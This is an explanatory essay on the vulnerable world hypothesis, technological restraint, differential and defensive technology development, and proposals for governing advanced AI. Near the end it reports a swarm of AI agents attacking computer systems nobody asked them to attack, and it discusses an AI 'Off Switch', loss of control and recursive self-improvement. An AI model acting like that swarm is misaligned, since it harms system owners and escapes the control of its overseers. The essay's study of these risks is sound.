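He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it worked, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support giving up some lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. But such restrictions mainly delay the danger, and they do not remove it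 if attack remains easier than defense however far technology advances.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize research on existential risk for seeming to assume technological determinism, roughly the belief that technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Bostrom's argument requires only the weaker claim that, among many competing scientists and governments, someone will probably develop what the others give up.

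Changing motives helps when the danger comes from a few powerful states, since persuading even one or two of them to be more peaceful could help a lot. It does little against weapons that anyone can make. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization (the "apocalyptic residual") would reduce that danger by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges from one to 10,000, the chance of that is about 7.5%, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range.

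That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each tried to release a civilization-ending pathogen and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. For the police to have a 99% chance of stopping them all, each attempt could have no more than about a one in 800,000 chance of success.

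Bostrom illustrates what this might require with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because governments could have only days or hours before the discovery is first used. He suggests that they could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused.

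Policing within countries would not stop governments from attacking one another or from refusing to monitor their own citizens. Bostrom therefore adds a global authority strong enough to stop them from doing either. He doubts governments would create one quickly enough after a new danger appeared. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

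This plan would permanently restrain what people do while allowing technology to keep advancing. Bostrom argues that with both policing and global governance in place, scientists could safely continue their research even if the hypothesis is true.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government able to stop every dangerous act could also stop every attempt to replace it. If it were cruel, the result could be an inescapable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom himself acknowledges the danger. He calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism" and describes a world government as a single point of failure, because if it came under the control of a harmful ideology or interest group, political experiments might never be possible again.

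Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, rebels won or foreign armies invaded. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and technology might stop a ruler's death or a rebellion from ending it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes a paper he cites on how an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years. But the post objects that he treats technology as what determines lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. This suggests that whether surveillance leads to permanent tyranny depends partly on how people divide control of it.

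A LessWrong essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that even a world government that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe would be dangerous. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and block any invention that might create rival centers of power. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. The essay notes that states have caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

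Bostrom replies that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns. He adds that the system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone saw a recording. A system built carefully in calm times might also forestall a worse one built in a panic. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The protection might also be worth some added risk of tyranny.

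The point about panic is the strongest of these because it compares the system with what governments would probably do otherwise. The last reply is weaker when the goal is existential security. Bostrom deliberately sets his threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe. Humanity could probably recover from losing 15% of its people, but not from a permanent tyranny. To justify a real risk of tyranny for the sake of humanity's long-term future, his supporters would need the stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions this version but mostly sets it aside.

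The danger of capture would also last as long as the system did, so even a small yearly chance would add up over the centuries. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against a danger themselves cause harm, and they think the study of existential risk currently poses a high response risk.

### What stagnation leaves in place

Halting technological progress could avoid some new dangers but would leave the old ones in place. Governments would still have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and scientists would stop improving vaccines and clean energy. MacAskill devotes a chapter of his book to this problem. According to Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff with no safety net, who will tire and fall if they stop climbing. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have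 had to keep burning fossil fuels until the fuels ran out.

MacAskill thinks permanent stagnation is unlikely, but that technology could plausibly stagnate for hundreds or thousands of years. This would make extinction or collapse more likely, and a society that emerged from the stagnation might have worse values than today's. His worry about existing dangers is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that any constant hazard is eventually fatal.

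One reply is that people can also give up weapons they already have. Joy thought that cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a hundred weapons would remove the threat of extinction from them. That seems right for the immediate danger, but a country that disarmed would still know how to build more.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* argues that "stagnation" is a misleading label for any society without economic growth. A society could indeed stop consuming more each year and still develop better vaccines. In MacAskill's climber analogy, humanity needs certain kinds of technical progress, not growth in everything. But research costs money, and a society with a fixed income could fund more of it only by spending less on something else.

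MacAskill's objection also applies much less to a selective ban like the one Joy wanted, in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies but continue with others. Scientists could then keep improving protection against the remaining dangers.

But under a selective ban, progress in permitted fields can make the forbidden technology easier to build. Doctors eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories officially keep the virus. In 2002, researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. By 2017, a small Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with about $100,000 worth of mail-order DNA. These advances made the restrictions on smallpox less effective, even though nobody had lifted them. Bostrom makes the same point by imagining elastic bands between some of the balls in his urn, so that drawing one pulls out others.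 Inspectors enforcing a permanent ban will therefore usually need more power over time.

### Does central control reduce the danger?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends political liberty and rapid technological progress as a better way to reduce the danger. It argues that most dangerous inventions probably have antidotes. Strict control of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. The more inventors there are, the more likely they are to find a danger and its antidote at the same time.

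That last effect is small unless progress is extremely broad. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before its antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it still comes out in an earlier batch about 45% of the time.

The essay's argument for speed is stronger. Faster progress shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy, much as it shortens every stage in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model. This helps against a danger that builds up slowly, but not against a weapon that terrorists would use within a month of its discovery.

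The essay argues that nearly every black ball will have an antidote because harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. But their number is little evidence that any of them can stop a particular weapon. More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, no country has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. Bostrom allows that protection against some technologies may be impossible, in which case the world would stay vulnerable until people changed how they governed it.

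The essay's doubts about governments are harder to answer. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels when they could tax them, so having the power to solve a problem does not mean they will use it well. Regulation also binds the most responsible people first. The essay argues that if the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, General Electric would obey and North Korea might not, leaving the technology to more dangerous users.

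Bostrom makes no overall recommendation, though his critics sometimes treat him as recommending a world government that suppresses dangerous research. The policies he suggests starting with are modest, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer monitoring of companies that supply synthetic DNA. The essay also grants that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could help. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether moderate measures could ever be enough than about what to do now.

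### How well has restraint held?

Scientists and governments have given up some biological technologies, for a time or indefinitely, and four cases show how such limits work in practice.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but almost all scientists appear to have followed it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and advised against the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.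 It began to relax them within three years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

Complying with the safety rules put some researchers at a disadvantage. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin in bacteria had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, where it found that it had copied rat insulin by mistake. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin first, using chemically synthesized DNA, which faced looser rules. Asilomar is a good example of a delay, because the pause lasted only about seven months and scientists used it to agree on precautions. But it is weak evidence about permanent bans, because nobody had to keep giving up the technology after it proved useful and fairly safe.

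Biological weapons are a closer test of lasting restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975. Joy called the American decision a "shining example of relinquishment". He explained that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them even if other countries did not follow.

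Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from the start. It secretly expanded its program through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian enterprise, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

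The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections. Countries that obeyed the treaty lost little in peacetime, partly because American advisers thought germ weapons had limited military value and the United States still had nuclear weapons. But in a war, they might have faced weapons they had given up. The convention is now just over fifty years old, and almost every country belongs to it. It has probably discouraged many governments from starting programs, but for its first seventeen years it did not stop one of the two most powerful governments from running one.

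Limits on human cloning have lasted longer without a known breach. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning to produce a child. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration, in 2005, and the United States has never passed a federal law against it, so enforcement depends on national laws, regulators and professional disapproval. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in nearly thirty years. But few people have had a strong reason to make one. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and most people who want a child have other options, so the bans mainly burden the few who could have a genetically related child in no other way.

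Restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations can inherit, broke down much sooner. In December 2015, scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad public agreement. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born before a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

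At least 75 countries had rules against the practice by 2020, a few with exceptions, and scientists have reported no further births. Restraint can therefore recover from a breach that harms only a few people. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, so they give up little by obeying the rules. This may not last if editing becomes safer and can do more than screening. In 2025, several American start-ups were already raising money to develop it.

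None of these three cases shows people permanently giving up something that offers large military or commercial advantages. Biological weapons come closest, but the Soviet Union cheated. The cases also provide little evidence about black balls, because civilization survived both the Soviet program and He's experiment even though each broke the rules.

Mirror life could become a better test of whether restraint can last. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that make up natural proteins and DNA. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human and animal immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that many of its natural predators could not attack it. It might then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create one without compelling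 evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave up the project.

This effort relies mainly on scientists and funders, and it is only two years old. It has required little sacrifice so far, because its supporters want to allow useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. There has also been little temptation to abandon it, since the scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Restraint will be harder to maintain if progress in building ordinary synthetic cells makes a mirror version easy enough for a single laboratory to build.

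## Can protective technology be developed before dangerous technology?

The main position between the restraint and passage views is that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. A ban on mirror bacteria, for example, fails as soon as one laboratory breaks it, but people who expect bans to fail eventually can still hope to have a defense ready by then.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom doubted that governments could completely stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines, because a few violations of the chemical ban do little harm. He thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops,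 and perhaps which comes first.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the researcher Michael Nielsen says he thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it does not stop everyone who is determined to develop the technology.

The policy works only if people can change the order in which they develop technologies. Sometimes they can't. For example, nobody could have built an electric telegraph before discovering electricity. But many technologies develop independently of each other. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

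### Safer substitutes

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turn Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against engineered viruses |
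| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

Unlike the other two, substitutes give people less reason to want the risky technology. Solar power also shows that deliberate support can change the order in which technologies arrive. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number sold. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth, so early buyers made solar power cheaper for later ones.

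A variant concerns knowledge instead of devices. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's proposal that progress on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety should outpace progress in AI capabilities.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version in November 2023. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The proposal is that people should build technologies that favor defense over attack and do not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

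Buterin thinks the two aims support each other because free societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, people face constant danger until somebody strong enough to protect them takes permanent control. He wants to avoid measures like the surveillance tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, since the people at the center can cause disasters too. He also rejects a general slowdown because it would delay great benefits and, unless governments were totalitarian, let whoever cheated most get ahead. He concludes that "the only way out is forward", though he concedes that slowing down can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

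In notes on the 2023 essay, Nielsen points out that although Buterin does not trust profit to fund the right technologies, he never explains how to change the market. The 2025 essay gives a partial answer. Courts could hold the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. The owners would then have a reason to pay for protection.

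### An example from biology

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Within a day of learning its genetic sequence, people can update pocket air testers to detect it. Within weeks, they have vaccine instructions that any modern hospital can use. Meanwhile, most people rely on filtered air, and many wear masks or stay at home when a test finds the virus.

These measures work by reducing how many people each patient infects. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and 60% of patients then avoid infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. The filters work even if nobody has identified the virus.

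A calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose that people will be able to engineer pandemic viruses in 20 years, and that good detection, filtering and vaccines will be in place everywhere in 40 years. Suppose also that, once engineering is possible, the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.15% a year without protection and 0.01% with it. The risk over the next hundred years is then 3.5%, close to Ord's estimate of one in thirty.

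| Change | Years without protection | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.5% |
| Protection comes 10 years earlier | 10 | 2.2% |
| Pathogen engineering comes 10 years earlier | 30 | 5.0% |
| Both come 10 years earlier | 20 | 3.6% |
| Both come in half the time | 10 | 2.3% |
| Protection comes first | 0 | 0.8% |

Bringing both protection and pathogen engineering forward by ten years would barely change the risk, because the gap between them would stay the same. Bostrom likewise called developments that help attack and defense equally "neutral" for security. Doubling the pace of both would lower the risk by halving the gap. Bringing protection alone forward by ten years would lower the risk slightly more, without speeding up anything else. Delaying pathogen engineering by ten years would help about as much, lowering the risk to 2.1%.

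### The cryptography case

Sandberg's chapter calls quantum-resistant encryption a clear example of the strategy. Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption. Cryptographers therefore designed replacements based on different mathematics, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards for them in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer.

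AI posed a threat first. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also decided to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away.

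People invented the defense before the attack, and it worked against a threat that was not its designers' main concern. But even these two companies had not yet fully installed it. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had supported the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible. Protection has to be in use before the danger arrives, and replacing old systems can take longer than designing new ones.

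Some of this was good luck. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. He added that the exception would be if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems on which cryptography relies, which he thought might happen. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found using AI, that significantly weakens one possible replacement, HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the discovery came early enough to be useful.

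Withholding the methods gains time, but probably not much. If two companies found weaknesses separately, others may too, and the joint statement warns that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

The encryption case is only weak evidence about existential risk. Broken encryption could do enormous damage but would be very unlikely to end humanity by itself. Engineers can also repair much of the internet with software updates, whereas protection against a new virus has to reach billions of people and the buildings they use.

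### Tools that serve both sides

Nielsen's main objection is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. In his example, two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival strikes first, 100 warheads get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of its rival's weapons, only ten of the remaining 100 get through. The shield protects the country best when it starts the war, so its rival has reason to fear the shield.

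In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, because it would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of destructive nanotechnology and an adequate defense. Nielsen answers that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, but he finds it plausible that using it to develop protection will be essential.

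The problem is much smaller for some technologies than for others. Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and thinks vaccines do so on balance. Sandberg recommends simple tools that act directly on the problem they are meant to solve. An air filter fits this description far better than a missile shield.

When a tool can help both attackers and defenders, its developer can give defenders access first. OpenAI said in September that it would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders may not have long to use such a head start. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare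 for AI-enabled attacks.

### Poor foresight

Experts can miss a technology's importance even when their job is to look for it. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Sandberg writes that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and that American engineers later used a translation to help design a stealth bomber.

A model that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, published in about 2015 shows how easily a judgment about which technology should come first can change. It used a 2008 survey of conference participants, whose median estimates were a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 19% chance of extinction from all causes. If safe AI would end the other dangers, getting it a year sooner would remove about 0.16 percentage points of risk. If 20 years of extra research would halve the risk from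 AI, each year of research would remove 0.125 points, so haste would be safer. If ten years would be enough, each year would remove 0.25 points, so delay would be safer. The answer changes at about 15 years, and nobody knows how much research is needed that precisely.

This is a strong reason to distrust detailed plans for the order of all technologies. It matters less for protection that works against many threats, because people do not have to predict which threat will come. Sandberg also thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes viruses more transmissible, or when the technology improves or spreads slowly. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the strategy may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. For example, low-carbon energy can still limit climate change long after the first coal-fired power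 stations were built. Nielsen advises having independent people regularly reassess whether a project is still protective.

### Spillovers and competitors

Work on protection can also make dangerous technology arrive sooner. Researchers who study how a virus might evade vaccines may discover how to make one that does. In the biology example, if a program brings protection forward by ten years and pathogen engineering forward by five, the risk still falls from 3.5% to 2.9%. The program would raise the risk only if it brought engineering forward by more than about nine years.

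Funders can make protective technology more likely to come first by choosing projects that reveal little to an attacker. Sandberg suggests developing universal vaccines against whole classes of pathogens instead of relying on experiments that make particular pathogens more dangerous. Funders could also support better screening of DNA orders, although publishing a screening method may help people evade it.

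Competitors who ignore the preferred order are a larger problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that it may be hard to coordinate a delay of all risky technologies together. Even well-meaning competitors can cause harm, through what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead.

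Sandberg observes that the curse becomes a blessing for protective work. If each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of supporting a useful vaccine project, there is again a 64% chance that at least one does. Speeding up protective technology therefore requires much less agreement than holding back dangerous technology. This is probably the best argument for the strategy, but it applies more to inventing protection than to installing it, because one funder can pay for the design of a better air filter, but millions of building owners have to buy it.

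### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that people may have little time to do all of this. According to the paper, AI will probably match the total research effort of humans within about two decades, and possibly much sooner. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Companies' computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year the same amount of computing power can run about ten times as many equally capable systems as the year before. Together, these two AI trends multiply AI's research effort by about 25 each year.

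Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, the paper estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would take a roughly 600-fold increase in effort. In its conservative scenario, effort grows 10-million-fold in the decade after AI matches humans. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the required increase to 10,000-fold, this growth would be a thousand times what is needed.

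That margin leaves a lot of room for error in the average pace, but it is less informative about the pace in any one field. The paper predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology will advance fastest, and that drug development will lag because trials on people take time. Average progress could therefore reach a century's worth while medicine advances by less.

People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper compares the effect to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only 100 minutes a day. Checking AI's work can already be a bottleneck. Green's blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that experts may still have to check whether a computer-verified proof of a subtle attack states the right theorem.

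This uneven acceleration can reverse the order in which the technologies arrive. Suppose that at today's pace, protection against pandemics would be in place in 20 years and dangerous pathogen engineering would arrive in 40. If AI makes pathogen design ten times as fast but only doubles the speed of testing and installing protection, engineering arrives in four years and protection in ten. People would then be exposed for six years to a danger they would otherwise have been ready for.

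The paper recommends preparing before the acceleration begins. Governments could install germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors, stockpile advanced protective equipment and build systems to track new pathogens. The paper argues against leaving this to a later, aligned superintelligence, because some dangers will probably arrive first. Developers can also influence which uses of AI come first, and getting a helpful one even a few months earlier could matter a great deal during rapid change. The paper also suggests that faster progress in AI algorithms now might make the later acceleration less abrupt, by leaving fewer improvements for AI to find all at once.

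Buterin acknowledges how much his program depends on having enough time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden leap that lets whoever discovers it first outrun everyone else. The criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling was that defensive acceleration might work if powerful AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. He would respond first with liability rules. If those weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare.

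## What does each side want governments to do about advanced AI?

Buterin would make a deep cut in the world's computing power only at a critical moment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say governments should now build the ability to make such a cut, and they think a halt to AI development could last for decades. Their programme is the strictest of the four main ones for advanced AI. The others are a ban with stated conditions for lifting it, continued development under safety rules, and a race to build the most powerful systems first.

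### A global halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" for AI, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring technology needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have reason to want it, because the same monitoring would help keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

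Governments would use the Off Switch once there was enough political will. They would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system already out of control, then move from a short pause to a long moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. The moratorium would last until AI researchers were justifiably confident that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. Countries might then resume development in a single joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Barnett and Scher largely leave that question for later.

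The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what such a moratorium could look like in law. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how much more progress would lead to superintelligence, countries would also give up activities that bring it materially closer. They would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty.

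Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for a similar treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would ban anyone from owning more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they would outlaw publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI. They think that if diplomacy fails, countries should be prepared to destroy a data center that breaks the rules, even at the risk of war.

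All of them believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. At a risk that high, it hardly matters whether future generations count. Even Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people alive today, recommends waiting 14 years if the risk is 80% and research removes 1% of it a year. But at Ord's estimate of 10%, someone who counted only people alive today and expected research to remove 5% of the remaining risk each year would not want a halt. At that level of risk, the case for a long halt depends on counting future generations.

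Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. In the second, governments continue to regulate AI companies lightly. In the third, rival countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
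|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgments of a successful halt, which they admit would be hard to achieve. They acknowledge that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and shared enforcement could reduce that danger. They doubt that Buterin's defensive acceleration would make light regulation safe, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against.

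### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute wants people to keep using AI tools in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organizers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

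The ban would begin immediately, without proof of danger, so developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe. But the statement includes no chip limits, inspections or procedure for deciding whether the two conditions are met. It also doesn't specify whether the ban would cover the steps toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would ban those steps too, because it is hard to tell where superintelligence begins. The statement's vagueness probably helped attract signatures, but a government could not enforce it as written.

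Neither the statement nor Barnett and Scher's plan specifies how small a risk would be safe enough. Suppose again that research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. By the earlier formula, waiting until the risk from superintelligence falls to one in a thousand gives humanity its best chance only if the background hazard is about 0.005% a year. That is not far above Ord's figure for existing state risks, but only a twentieth of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. With their figure, the best time to go ahead is when the risk has fallen to 2%, which few scientists would call safe. Anyone who insists on a very strict standard therefore has to believe that the world will be fairly safe while it waits.

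The requirement of public support does not follow from any of the models of when to launch. Those models calculate the launch date that would give humanity the best chance of survival, or people alive today the longest lives, regardless of public approval. Ord and Häggström argue for requiring approval on moral grounds instead. If the public rejected a system that scientists considered safe, the ban would stay in place, even if the delay made humanity's survival less likely.

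### Continued development under safeguards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban, but his proposals became much stricter during 2026. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Quartz), which is close to a pure statement of the passage view. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped.

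He therefore wanted to slow those countries instead. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his argument that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that nobody should give its AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical period. He also supported laws to protect civil liberties from governments that misuse AI.

By June, Amodei wanted binding rules for developers too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the most advanced AI models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would consider harsher measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material that people could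 turn into weapons. He also wanted regulators to approve AI-assisted medicines faster, partly because this could strengthen defenses against biological attack. Restricting dangerous models while speeding up defensive technology is a form of differential technological development.

In September, Amodei called for slowing AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). And a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

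He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late and briefly, and it would work only if research made fast progress. To halve the risk in two years, researchers would have to remove about 30% of the remaining risk each year. If they removed only 5% each year, a 20% risk would still be about 18% after two years.

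Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, but he proposes legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training an advanced model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
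- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models, and the government can block both their release and their internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.
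- Further rules moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the whole industry.

The last of these is the most direct restraint on the list. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of ability are developed within a country or worldwide. The group earlier proposed an international agreement that would come before serious American regulation, but now suggests that starting with American rules may be good.

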